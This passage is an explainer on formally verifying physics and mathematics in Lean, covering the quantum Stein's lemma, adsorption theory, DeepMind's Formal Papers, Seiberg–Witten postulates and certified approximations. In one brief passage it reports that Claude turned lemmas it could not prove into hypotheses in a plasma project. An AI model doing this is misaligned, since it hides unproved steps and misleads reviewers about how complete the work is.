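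Lean has checked that an unstable potential can satisfy the condition, but it has not checked Theorem 1 itself. The theorem reworks the condition, and Tooby-Smith did not formalize that step because he thought the connection was clear from the 2006 paper. He wrote and checked the definitions himself with little use of AI, which makes a mistranslation less likely, and anyone can confirm the instability by hand with the fields above.

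### A repaired proof in quantum information

For the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, by contrast, people found the error and Lean checked the repair. The lemma is about how well an experimenter can verify a quantum state. Suppose a device is meant to produce copies of a state ρ, and the experimenter tests n copies to tell ρ from some alternative. If the chance of wrongly rejecting ρ is fixed at some small value, the best test's chance of wrongly accepting the alternative shrinks roughly like e^(−nR), and the lemma gives the rate R.

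In the original lemma the alternative consists of n independent copies of one state σ, and R is the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), a measure of how different the two states are. A 2010 paper extended this to alternatives chosen from a whole set, such as all states without entanglement, in which the n systems may be correlated with each other. The rate then becomes

R = lim (1/n) min D(ρⁿ‖σₙ) as n → ∞,

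where ρⁿ stands for n copies of ρ and the minimum is over all allowed states σₙ of n systems. This gives relative entropy a practical meaning as a measure of entanglement and other quantum resources.

*Lean-Quantum* recounts how researchers found a gap in the 2010 proof. In 2022, they noticed a gap in an early version of another paper whose strategy drew on that proof, then found a corresponding gap in the proof itself. Later work showed that the lemma is true. Hayashi and Yamasaki proved a stronger version in 2024 that needs weaker assumptions, and a separate proof established the lemma under its original assumptions.

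*A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* follows the proof by Hayashi and Yamasaki. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati chose this proof because the other one needs infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib supports less well. The main argument was sound, but they had to correct two steps that mishandle infinity.

One equation in the written proof subtracts two relative entropies and then cancels terms as if they were finite, but relative entropy can be infinite. For ordinary probabilities, it is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all outcomes i, which is infinite if any outcome has qᵢ = 0 and pᵢ > 0. The cancellation then fails, since (5 + ∞) − ∞ need not be 5. The three physicists rearranged the argument so that it uses only addition.

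A later step shows that the gap between two quantities, R₁ and R₂, which depend on a sequence of states, can be made arbitrarily small. Given any sequence, a lemma provides another whose gap is smaller by a fixed factor, and the proof applies this lemma repeatedly. The written proof starts "with any sequence", but if R₂ is infinite and R₁ is finite, the gap is infinite, and multiplying it by a factor such as one half leaves it infinite. The proof needs a starting sequence for which R₂ is finite, which is easy to find in this setting.

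Lean could catch the faulty subtraction only because the physicists' definition allowed relative entropy to be infinite, as it is in textbooks. They had considered following Mathlib's usual practice of setting infinite values to 0, because real numbers are much easier to work with. They write that they could not have caught the error under that definition, because every relative entropy would have been finite and the subtraction valid. The theorem would then have been about a slightly different quantity.

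Published definitions of a quantum resource theory, the framework in which the lemma applies, were also too imprecise to formalize in Lean. They commonly combine two systems with the tensor product, which does not specify who holds each system. Two qubits with Alice and none with Bob form the same mathematical space as one qubit each, but Alice and Bob can share entanglement only in the second case. The Lean definition labels each space to distinguish such cases.

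As of October 2025, the formal proof still assumed a few standard facts, including the data processing inequality, which states that no physical operation on two states can make them easier to tell apart. *Lean-Quantum* proved the inequality for every finite-dimensional system in July 2026, and describes this result as the last component needed to complete the formal proof. The published proof of the inequality relied on calculus with operators, which *Lean-Quantum* replaced with inequalities between ordinary numbers, which were easier to formalize.

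### Unstated conditions in adsorption theory

Missing conditions of this kind are more common than false theorems, and they occur in much simpler derivations. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues formalized two theories of adsorption and had to add several conditions that the original derivations had not stated.

Langmuir's theory treats a surface as a set of sites that each hold at most one gas molecule. If S sites are empty and A are occupied, gas at pressure P sticks at a rate kₐPS and molecules leave at a rate k_dA, where kₐ and k_d are constants. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. With K = kₐ/k_d, the occupied fraction is

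A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP).

A chemist derives this in three lines, but a proof in Lean also needs k_d and S to be nonzero. K is defined by dividing by k_d, so k_d cannot be zero. If S could be zero, S = 0 and A = 0 would satisfy the equilibrium equation, although they describe a surface with no sites. Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0, so the left side would then be 0 while the right side could be any value between 0 and 1.

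The BET theory, named after Brunauer, Emmett and Teller, allows molecules to pile up in layers. Let x be the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses into a liquid, and let C describe how much more strongly the first layer binds than the others. The part of the surface covered by exactly i layers is then proportional to Cxⁱ. Adding up all the layers gives the average number of molecules per site:

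Cx / ((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx)).

The derivation sums the infinite series x + x² + x³ + …, which converges for positive x only if x < 1. For x = 2 and C = 100, the formula gives about −1.005 layers. Lean assigns 0 to a series that does not converge, so without the condition x < 1 the two sides of the equation would disagree and no proof could succeed.

Neither omission would mislead a practising chemist, who would know that the theory is meant for gases below their condensation pressure and would notice a negative amount of gas at once. The omitted conditions matter more when software or an AI system applies a formula automatically, because it may lack that background knowledge.

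### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In all these cases, people spent months on a handful of papers. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a collection of tens of thousands of papers that AI had formalized. According to its disclaimer, Lean's kernel has checked every formalization and none contains `sorry`, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers.

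Press reports give different sizes for the collection. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a reader's contribution by miho to a Czech technology site, gives 25,031 papers, 90 per cent of them from 2021 to 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside count of 27,939 on 5 December. Most of the papers are preprints in mathematics and computer science, so the collection covers little physics.

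The 1,109 papers with an entry under "Refuted Key Results" drew attention. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains how these entries arise. Google's model Gemini 4 translated each paper's definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. When the model could not prove a translated statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and had Lean check it. An entry therefore means that Lean has accepted a disproof of the AI's translation of an important claim.

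The paper may still be right, because the AI may have mistranslated the claim or missed a condition that is stated elsewhere in the text or that specialists take for granted. It may also have worked from an old version that the authors have since corrected. Some disproofs rely on what the project calls megatheorems, which are results from the literature that it enters as axioms because their proofs are not yet in any library. If a megatheorem is misstated, a disproof that relies on it does not show that the paper is wrong. The project lists these dependencies for each paper, so readers can see which disproofs to treat with suspicion.

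The examples in the press range from small slips to serious objections. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assume that a loss function has a smallest value. Some functions have none. For example, e^(−x) approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it. The AI proved a counterexample of this kind in Lean, added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. According to 新智元, the project's notes describe this as a repairable gap. A 2026 paper on quantum computing had four discrepancies, and correcting them changed neither its algorithm nor its estimated running time.

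Two other reported errors would be more damaging if confirmed. A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* on ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages, claims that certain averages approach 1, but the AI's report gives a case in which their real part stays at ½. miho notes that the disputed claim is also in the published version. The AI repaired this step with a different approximation but reported further problems that it could not repair. The other paper, from the 2026 computer science conference ICALP, adds a rule to a system of proof rules and claims that this makes the system more powerful. According to the AI's report, the new rule already follows from the old ones, so it would add no power. The report disputes three of the paper's claims and offers no repair.

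These accounts rely on the AI's own reports and on blog posts about them. The records are labeled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that AI agents reviewed them and nobody had yet asked the papers' authors. No human check of the 1,109 entries seems to have been published yet, but the release is only days old. The ICALP objection should be among the easier to settle, because a specialist only has to check whether the new rule can be derived from the old ones.

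### From cases to an error rate

Tooby-Smith was not looking for mistakes when he formalized the Higgs paper, in one of the first attempts to formalize a research paper in physics, but he found that its main theorem was false. He therefore suggests that many physics papers may contain similar errors.

That may be true, but one case is very weak evidence for it. Suppose physicists had formalized three randomly chosen papers and found a serious error in one. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. In practice, the papers are not chosen at random. The 2006 paper was expected to be correct, which should have made an error less likely, so finding one supports Tooby-Smith's concern. On the other hand, people tend to formalize papers with sharp, general theorems, and a single borderline case can make such a theorem false. A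 paper that estimates a quantity to within 10 per cent does not fail so easily. Errors are also more likely to be reported, because an error in a well-known paper merits an article, while a verified result may only be added to the library.

The DeepMind collection is large enough to remove the problem of small numbers. With 1,109 entries among 27,939 papers, the share is 4.0 per cent. To turn this into an error rate, one needs two more numbers:

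error rate = 0.04p + 0.96u,

where p is the share of marked papers in which a key claim really is false, and u is the share of such papers among the unmarked ones. Neither is known. If a quarter of the marks were right and the AI had missed nothing, the rate would be 1 per cent. If a quarter were right and 5 per cent of the unmarked papers also had a false key claim, it would be 5.8 per cent. So the figure of 4 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

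There are good reasons to think u is not zero. An AI translator can silently correct a mistake or replace a claim with a weaker one that it can prove. Scientific American reports that systems from the company Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors in papers. One of them, Gauss, turned a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the paper. Such corrections are useful, but they enter the statistics only if the system records them. Megatheorems can also hide errors, because a paper that relies on someone else's false theorem will pass if the project has entered that theorem as an axiom.

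The rate also depends on what counts as an error. The 2010 paper on Stein's lemma had a broken proof of a true theorem, so it counts as an error only if flawed proofs of correct results are included. The adsorption theories count only if every unstated condition is treated as an error. By that strict standard, the audit of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* gives an error rate of 14 per cent, mostly from trivial omissions. In the DeepMind collection, miho puts the share of papers with lesser remarks, such as differences in wording, at 75 per cent.

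When AI systems check papers without formalizing them, the reported error rate varies even more with which errors are counted. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective errors in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. It flagged at least one error in 99.2 per cent of the papers, and 54 per cent of the errors concerned mathematics or formulas. But it flagged errors that might affect how readers interpret the results in only 30.8 per cent of NeurIPS papers and 23.8 per cent of ICLR papers. These are the checker's own judgements and, unlike DeepMind's entries, do not come with a Lean-verified counterexample.

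Experts could replace much of this guesswork by examining a random sample of the marked papers. With 200 of the 1,109, they could estimate p to within about seven percentage points. They could also sort the confirmed errors into missing conditions, broken proofs of true theorems and false main results. Estimating u would take much longer, because unmarked papers come with no counterexample to start from, and experts would have to compare every key statement with its source. Such a sample isn't yet possible in physics because the formal libraries still lack the definitions most papers would need.

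## Can physical assumptions be written into a formal proof?

The missing conditions in adsorption theory were easy to add because each was a simple statement about a number. Physicists also rely on much larger assumptions that they often have no prospect of proving, for example that a certain quantum theory exists and has a certain symmetry. A proof assistant can still use these assumptions, because it only has to check what follows from them.

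### Hypotheses and axioms

Lean offers two ways to enter a physical assumption. One is to make it a hypothesis of a theorem or a condition in a definition, like the positive mass in the kinetic-energy example. The theorem then covers only systems that meet the condition. The other is to declare the assumption with the `axiom` command. Any later proof can then use it, even if it doesn't appear in the theorem's statement.

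Krippendorf and colleagues discourage axioms because incompatible ones undermine everything built on them. Suppose one physicist adds the conservation of energy to a library, and another, who studies friction, adds that a system loses energy between time 0 and time 1:

```
axiom energy : ℝ → ℝ
axiom conserved : ∀ t, energy t = energy 0
axiom friction : energy 1 < energy 0

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := by
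  have h := friction
  rw [conserved 1] at h
  exact absurd h (lt_irrefl _)
```

By the first assumption, the energy at time 1 equals the energy at time 0. Substituting this into the second assumption gives a number less than itself, which is a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. If a statement A is true, then "A or P" is true for every statement P, and if A is also false, P must be true. The theorem therefore proves every statement P, including 2 + 2 = 5, and any file that imports the two axioms can use it.

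If the two assumptions are hypotheses instead, the theorem applies only to an energy function that is both constant and decreasing. No such function exists, so nobody can use the theorem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem is still worthless, but a reader may not notice, as with the impossible commutation relation for complex numbers.

One example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. Suppose the first physicist assumes only that energy never increases. The function e^(−t) meets this condition and also decreases between times 0 and 1. If the assumptions led to a contradiction, the same contradiction could be derived about e^(−t), and Lean's ordinary mathematics would be inconsistent too.

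### The Seiberg–Witten solution

The most ambitious attempt to formalize an unproved physical argument is *Axioms for physical reasoning*, by the Harvard physicist Michael Douglas (2026). It concerns a result that Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten published in 1994 about a theory related to those that describe the strong and weak forces. This theory has extra symmetries, called N = 2 supersymmetry, which link particles of different spin.

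At low energies the theory resembles electromagnetism, with electric charges, magnetic charges and a coupling τ that gives the strength of the force. The coupling depends on a complex number u, which labels the theory's possible vacuum states. Seiberg and Witten claimed that the geometry of a curve determines this low-energy behaviour exactly. In the simplest case, with symmetry group SU(2), the curve is

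y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴,

where Λ sets the energy scale. Integrals around two loops on the curve give two numbers, a and a_D. No particle with electric charge n_e and magnetic charge n_m can be lighter than |n_e a + n_m a_D|, and particles called BPS states have exactly this mass.

The right side of the equation is zero at x = ±√(u + Λ²) and x = ±√(u − Λ²). Two of these zeros merge when u = Λ² or u = −Λ². A loop on the curve then shrinks to a point, the integral around it vanishes, and a charged particle becomes massless. At u = Λ² this particle is a magnetic monopole, and at u = −Λ² it is a dyon, which has both electric and magnetic charge.

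Physicists trust the solution because independent calculations agree with it. A rigorous proof would first require a mathematical construction of the quantum theory, which nobody has. Douglas instead wrote the physical assumptions as eight postulates. For SU(2) they are roughly as follows:

- H0: One electromagnetic field and its supersymmetric partners remain at low energies, and charges are whole numbers in suitable units.
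- H1: A single function F, the prepotential, determines a_D = F′(a) and τ = F″(a). The imaginary part of τ is positive, which rules out states with negative probability.
- H2: The low-energy description breaks down exactly where a charged particle becomes massless.
- H3: Taking u once around such a point changes a and a_D by a rule that depends on the massless particle's charge.
- H4: Which charges count as electric is a convention, and changing it leaves the masses the same.
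- H5: A symmetry, u → −u, maps the set of breakdown points to itself.
- H6: Where the force is weak, F is a known expression plus corrections from instantons, a type of quantum fluctuation. The corrections come in powers of Λ⁴.
- H7: Changing the size of Λ only rescales the theory, and multiplying Λ by i, which leaves Λ⁴ the same, only relabels charges.

Douglas regards these eight assumptions as consequences of supersymmetry and a few facts about the particular theory, but in Lean a theorem's statement must include them as conditions. He uses the `axiom` command only for pure mathematics, and the SU(2) results depend on five textbook theorems that he chose not to prove.

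### What follows from the postulates

For SU(2), Lean confirms that a suitable coupling exists and gives it as a ratio of two elliptic integrals. It also confirms that the coupling is unique, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric. The physical conditions imply that

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²),

where λ is a classical function. Whenever two values of τ have the same λ, a change of convention for the charges turns one into the other. Any two solutions therefore differ only by such a change, and it must be the same change throughout a connected region. Square roots behave similarly: two continuous solutions of f(u)² = g(u) can differ only by an overall sign if g is never zero on a connected region.

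Seiberg and Witten assumed that particles become massless at exactly two values of u. Douglas derived this number for a certain class of curves. His versions of H2 and H3 allow 12ℓ − 10 such values, where ℓ is a positive whole number, so there could be 2, 14, 26 and so on. H7 then rules out everything except 2. The formal proof makes clear which assumption excludes the other possibilities, which is easy to lose track of in an informal argument.

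These theorems use simpler versions of the eight general definitions, adapted to a single coupling, so a reviewer has to compare those versions with the list as well.

For larger symmetry groups, SU(N), the project is only an outline. It assumes, as a single axiom, that a solution exists for every suitable curve and that any two solutions agree up to a change of convention. The two main SU(N) theorems are almost the same as this axiom, so deriving them from it adds little. Douglas leaves the construction that would replace the axiom to future work.

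### How Douglas checked the assumptions

Separate numerical software ran 278 checks at a precision of 30 to 40 digits, including checks of the assumed identities and the formula for λ(τ(u)). These checks can catch a wrong sign or factor in the mathematics, but they do not test the physics. They can also miss logical gaps. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 checks before an AI reviewer found three gaps in it, one of which was an axiom that guaranteed a suitable value at each point but not that the values formed a smooth function.

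Douglas wrote the project with heavy use of Claude and had Gemini and Codex review it. Two human experts, Jeremy Avigad and Sergey Cherkis, read the manuscript. Review and revision exposed several faults in the assumptions:

- The first version made a, a_D and τ single-valued functions of u. Only a constant τ can meet that condition, and it describes a theory without interactions.
- H3 was true automatically, so it excluded nothing.
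- H5 required a symmetry that returns to the start after exactly four steps. For SU(2) this was impossible, because u → −u returns after two.
- H6 allowed arbitrary instanton corrections, so every function F satisfied it.

The repaired H6 seems to have the opposite fault. It requires the first instanton correction to satisfy c₁(ta) = t⁻²c₁(a), as a function of the form constant/a² does. But the definition printed in the paper's appendix also requires c₁ to be differentiable everywhere, including at a = 0, where constant/a² is infinite. Multiplying the scaling rule by t² gives

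c₁(a) = t²c₁(ta).

As t approaches 0, the right side approaches 0, so c₁ must be zero everywhere. All later corrections must be zero for the same reason. As printed, H6 therefore rules out the instanton corrections it is supposed to describe, and the true Seiberg–Witten solution does not satisfy it. Excluding a = 0 would fix this. The SU(2) theorems are unaffected because they use only the general behaviour of the coupling where the force is weak.

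A proof that the known solution satisfies all the postulates would have exposed the problem. Douglas lists two parts of that proof, the prepotential and H3, as unfinished for SU(2). The proof would also show that the postulates are consistent. Consistency is especially important for the SU(N) skeleton, because its axiom asserts that something satisfies the postulates. That axiom also covers SU(2), where the earlier, impossible H5 would have made it false, and Lean could then have proved anything from it.

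### Is this a standard for AI-generated physics?

Douglas calls the method "an effective standard" for validating AI-generated results in theoretical physics. He argues that AI derivations typically go wrong by inventing an assumption rather than through bad algebra, and that a formal proof must state every assumption explicitly. This is an advantage over a written derivation, where a false premise can look like a derived result.

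But the assumptions are not all in one place. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists only the mathematical axioms, which the project records for each theorem, according to its package page, Reservoir's *seiberg-witten*. The command omits the physical postulates because they are hypotheses, so a reader has to find them by reading the theorem's statement and following each definition in it.

The project also tests the method on a result that physicists have trusted for three decades. Douglas could compare each postulate with a known solution, but a new AI result may not have one. The evidence so far supports the method as a way to organize an argument for review, but does not yet show how often reviewers would catch a false assumption. A trial could measure that by planting false assumptions, as was done with errors in the medical journals.

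### A quantum field with a construction

Physicists can construct simpler theories instead of postulating their properties. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean for the free massive scalar field in four dimensions. This field has a single number at each point, and its particles have mass but do not interact.

The construction treats time as a fourth direction of space, which turns the quantum field into a random one. Physicists usually write its probability distribution as e^(−S), where S is the action, multiplied by a uniform distribution over all possible fields. No such uniform distribution exists in infinitely many dimensions. The team instead specified how strongly the field at a point x correlates with the field at a point y:

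C(x, y) = m K₁(m|x − y|) / (4π²|x − y|),

where m is the mass and K₁ is a Bessel function that falls off with distance. A theorem by Minlos then guarantees that exactly one probability distribution has these correlations and the bell-curve statistics of a free field.

The team proved that this distribution satisfies the five Glimm–Jaffe axioms, which are conditions a theory must meet, not assumptions declared with Lean's `axiom` command. The first two require the function that encodes the field's statistics to be analytic and not to grow too fast. The third requires the statistics to stay the same under shifts, rotations and reflections. The fourth, reflection positivity, ensures that the resulting quantum theory has no negative probabilities. The fifth requires averages over a long time to equal averages over all fields, which makes the vacuum unique.

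The constructed field shows that the five conditions are consistent. The first release assumed three mathematical results, including Minlos's theorem. Later releases proved two of them and avoided the third, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

An early mistake shows why consistency is not enough. The team first defined the correlations by the integral that physicists normally use, the Fourier transform of 1/(k² + m²). Ron Nissim, a mathematician who joined later, noticed that this integral converges only because positive and negative parts cancel. Mathlib assigns 0 to such an integral, which would make all the correlations, and therefore the field, zero. A zero field satisfies all five axioms, so Lean could have accepted a correct proof about a theory with no physical content.

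### Why interacting theories are harder

Describing the forces between real particles requires a theory with interactions, and nobody has constructed one in four dimensions that satisfies these axioms. One approach is to replace spacetime with a grid of points, where the theory is well defined, and then shrink the spacing to zero. Physicists have to readjust the masses and couplings as the grid gets finer, or the predictions become infinite. To complete the construction, they must prove that the results approach a limit, that the limit satisfies the axioms and that its particles still interact.

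Mathematicians succeeded with scalar fields in two and three dimensions. In four dimensions, Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the interaction in the standard scalar theory, φ⁴, disappears in the limit, leaving a free field. Physicists have good reasons to expect Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong force, to keep its interaction. Proving this is part of a Millennium Prize problem, and Douglas and colleagues report that even the three-dimensional version remains open.

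The theory that Seiberg and Witten studied is a supersymmetric extension of Yang–Mills theory, so it faces the same obstacle. This does not prevent a proof that H0–H7 are consistent, which needs only a curve and its integrals. But nobody can prove that the quantum theory satisfies the postulates without first constructing it.

### Units and dimensions

Nearly every physical formula also assumes that its quantities have compatible dimensions. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption part of each quantity's type. A dimension is a list of exponents, so velocity has 1 for length and −1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and Lean allows two quantities to be added only when their exponents match. If someone writes the height of a falling ball as h − ½gt and forgets to square the time, Lean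 rejects the formula because h is a length and gt is a velocity.

Wrong numbers can get through. The Lennard-Jones potential gives the energy of two molecules a distance r apart as

V = 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶),

where ε is an energy and σ a length. The ratio σ/r has no dimension, so V would still be an energy if someone typed 10 instead of 12, or 2 instead of the leading 4. Bobbin and colleagues proved that V is zero at r = σ, but both wrong formulas have this property too. A better test is to prove that the lowest energy is −ε. With s = (σ/r)⁶, the correct formula becomes 4ε(s² − s), which is lowest at s = ½ and equals −ε there. The version with the exponent 10 reaches only about −0.74ε, and the version with the factor 2 reaches −0.5ε.

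Dimensional analysis also cannot determine the factor of 2π in the formula for a pendulum's period. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) explains that dimensions show only that the period is √(L/g) times some function of the swing angle.

The dimensions themselves can also be wrong. Bobbin and colleagues correctly list the unit of Boltzmann's constant k as kg m²/(s² K), but their Lean definition leaves out the mass. Lean accepts the definition because the stated dimension and the formula for the constant omit mass in the same way. k times a temperature then has the dimension of velocity squared. The mistake would appear as soon as someone tried to add that product to an energy.

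### Does a list of assumptions only move the judgement?

Writing the assumptions into a formal proof does not remove the need for the physicist's judgement, but moves it from the derivation to the list of assumptions. Douglas argues that checking a short, explicit list is a finite task, while few people can check every step of a long derivation. The fault in H6 supports this argument, because it is in a definition a few lines long and anyone can find it with one line of algebra, without reading the proofs. But it remained after repeated revision by an expert and several AI models, so a short list is not necessarily easy to check.

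A short list of assumptions is also little help if it contains the difficult part of the argument. Claude made this kind of assumption in Ilin's plasma project when it turned lemmas it could not prove into hypotheses. Reviewers therefore need to check whether each assumption has support independent of the result it helps to prove. The five mathematical axioms behind the SU(2) results have such support because each is a textbook theorem, but the SU(N) axiom is so close to the conclusion that it does not.

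Physicists can also derive some assumptions from more basic ones. Douglas's simplest example is the lower limit on a particle's mass, M ≥ |Z|, where Z = n_e a + n_m a_D. The rules of supersymmetry give a matrix with eigenvalues M + |Z| and M − |Z|. This type of matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so M − |Z| ≥ 0. Mathlib already has the linear algebra needed for this proof. A reviewer would then have to accept the rules of supersymmetry, but would not have to accept the mass limit as a separate assumption.

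### Whether the model describes nature

A proof cannot settle whether a model describes nature. The Lean theorem about the Lennard-Jones force applies to any two molecules that obey the potential, but only measurements can show how closely argon atoms follow it. No known force obeys N = 2 supersymmetry, so the Seiberg–Witten solution could be correct without describing anything physicists have observed.

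A formal proof makes a failed prediction more informative. If a proof derives a number from a list of hypotheses and a sound measurement disagrees with it, at least one hypothesis must be false for the system measured. With Karplus and Kroll's unverified calculation, no one could tell from the disagreement alone whether the theory or the arithmetic was wrong.

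## Can approximations be verified?

A proof assistant cannot check sin θ ≈ θ as written, because the sign ≈ does not specify how large the error may be or which angles the approximation covers. Replacing ≈ with = gives a false equation, since the two sides are equal only at θ = 0, and a test at random points would reject it.

### From "approximately equal" to a theorem

An error bound supplies both. For every angle θ in radians,

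|sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6.

The other option is a limit statement, which describes what happens as some quantity shrinks or grows. Let a be a pendulum's amplitude, the largest angle it reaches, and T₀ = 2π√(L/g) its textbook period. The true period T satisfies

T/T₀ = 1 + a²/16 + O(a⁴) as a → 0.

The last term means exactly that there are positive numbers C and r such that the error is at most Ca⁴ whenever a is smaller than r. This would be true even if C had to be a million and r a billionth, so it gives no error bound for a swing of 0.2 radians until someone works out C and r.

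### A pendulum with a time limit

For a pendulum swinging with an amplitude of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, replacing sin θ by θ causes an error of at most 0.0013, which is less than 1 per cent of the amplitude. One might therefore expect the approximate motion, a cos ωt with ω = √(g/L), to stay within about 1 per cent of the true motion.

The small-angle approximation does not stay close to the pendulum's true motion. The true period is about 1.0025 times T₀, so the approximate pendulum gains 1/400 of a cycle with each swing. After about 200 swings, which take less than seven minutes with a one-metre string, it is half a cycle ahead, at the far left when the true pendulum is at the far right. The error is then 0.4 radians, twice the amplitude.

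A correct claim has to include the time. If the pendulum starts at rest at angle a, with a less than π, then

|θ(t) − a cos ωt| ≤ a³ωt/6 for every t ≥ 0.

To prove this, let e be the difference between the two motions. Subtracting their equations gives e″ + ω²e = ω²(θ − sin θ), which describes an oscillator that starts at rest and is subject to a small push. The push is never larger than ω²a³/6, because the pendulum never swings beyond a. Such a push can move the oscillator by at most a³ωt/6 in time t.

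For a = 0.2, the bound guarantees an error below 0.02 radians for a little over two swings. The actual error takes about six swings to reach that size. Guaranteed bounds are often pessimistic because they must cover the worst case at every step.

The error of the small-angle approximation at any fixed time goes to zero as the amplitude does, but at any fixed amplitude it eventually becomes about as large as it can be. Confusing these two claims is the same quantifier mistake that made the theorem about two Higgs fields false. Textbooks often make the mistake easier by recommending the approximation for "small angles" without mentioning time. Using the more accurate period T₀(1 + a²/16) extends the time limit but doesn't remove it, since the approximate pendulum is still half a cycle out after about 87,000 swings.

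### Approximations with known bounds

The pendulum is an easy case because mathematicians have long known error bounds for Taylor expansions and for many numerical methods. Proofs for other approximations in physics took decades of work, and some methods that physicists use every day still have no proof.

The trapezium rule is typical of the numerical methods with known bounds. It estimates the area under a curve f between x = p and x = q by cutting it into n strips with straight tops. The error is at most

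M(q − p)³/(12n²),

where M is the largest size of f″ on the interval. Doubling the number of strips therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. To use it, someone must find a value for M that holds at every point of the interval, and sampling f″ at a thousand points cannot guarantee that.

Interval arithmetic can verify approximations by replacing each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Each operation then returns a range that contains every possible result. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then 1 − x is too, so their product x(1 − x) must also lie between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is correct but crude, since the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range of x into halves lowers the bound to 0.5, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 0.375.

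Isabelle has a command called `approximation` that carries out such calculations inside a proof. Another, `real_asymp`, proves limit statements. As *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) explains, it expands a function into a series near the limit and reads off the leading terms. Take √(n² + n) − n as n grows. Both parts grow without limit, so the ordinary rule for subtracting limits does not apply, but the expansion

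√(n² + n) − n = ½ − 1/(8n) + …

shows that the limit is ½. The command handles functions built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and sines. In one of the paper's proofs, it replaced a tedious argument about a limit with a single line. The published proof had left that step out as routine.

*Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) describes the formal proof of a recent theorem about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns are unavoidable. The long proof relies heavily on these commands, using `real_asymp` 60 times and `approximation` 30 times, and Isabelle checks all of it in under nine minutes. A physicist could use the same kind of tool on an expansion in a small parameter if its functions were this simple.

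### Solutions found by neural networks

Many equations in physics have solutions that no one can write down exactly, and researchers now train neural networks to approximate them. Training reduces the residual, which is what is left after substituting a candidate solution into the equation and moving every term to one side. An exact solution has a residual of zero everywhere.

In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) used such networks to look for steep water waves shaped by both gravity and surface tension. They turned one candidate into an explicit formula, a constant plus 150 cosine terms. Its residual was around 10⁻¹⁴ at the sample points, but this didn't establish how large the residual was between those points or how much of the measured value was rounding error.

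They answered both questions with interval arithmetic. They bounded how fast the residual can change, which limits how far it can rise between grid points. Other bounds cover rounding and the waves too fine for the grid to represent. Together, these bounds prove that the residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere, roughly ten times the sampled value.

Lean checks the argument that leads from the interval bounds to this result, but it takes the bounds as inputs and does not repeat the interval calculation. Shavit and colleagues state that the result does not depend on the language model that helped them write the software. This is true of the part that Lean checks, but the model also helped write the interval program, which they consider too long and delicate for referees to check line by line. A mistake in that program could produce a false bound that Lean would accept.

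Even a certified small residual does not show that an exact solution is nearby. The approximate pendulum's residual in the true equation never exceeds 0.0013ω², yet after 200 swings its position is as wrong as possible. An exact solution may not even exist. The equation x² + 0.0001 = 0 has a residual of only 0.0001 at x = 0, but it has no real solution.

Proving that a small residual means an exact solution is nearby requires knowing how much the residual changes when the candidate changes. For the equation x² − 2 = 0, the candidate 1.414 has a residual of about 0.0006. The slope of x² − 2 is at least 2 between 1 and 2, so an exact solution must lie within 0.0003 of 1.414. The same step for the water wave requires bounds on the linearized equation and on the remaining nonlinear terms. Shavit and colleagues have not proved either bound and do not claim that an exact wave exists near their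 approximate one.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) studies when a small residual implies a small error, and concludes that one also needs to know how regular the functions are. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) certifies a range for the exact solution at chosen points. It separately bounds the error of the numerical system and the error in passing from that system to the original equation.

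For ordinary differential equations, which involve a single independent variable such as time, *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) obtains guaranteed limits on the true solution itself by finding a lower and an upper curve that the solution cannot cross. For an equation y′ = f(t, y), for example, a curve u(t) that starts above the solution and always satisfies u′ > f(t, u) will stay above it. Interval arithmetic can check this inequality over the whole time range. The method works even for some solutions that become infinite in a finite time.

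### From a theorem to running code

A bound on a method applies to a program only if the program carries out the method. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) connects a program to the method for the BET theory of adsorption, which chemists use to estimate the surface area of porous materials from the amount of gas they take up. Bobbin and colleagues had already formalized the theory's derivation.

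The theory predicts that a certain combination of pressure and uptake forms a straight line, and the surface area follows from the slope and intercept. Real data are straight only over part of the pressure range, so someone has to choose which part to fit. In an earlier study, 61 laboratories analysed the same data sets, and for some materials the highest reported area was more than five times the lowest. A program called BETSI removes most of this freedom by trying every run of consecutive data points and choosing among them by fixed rules.

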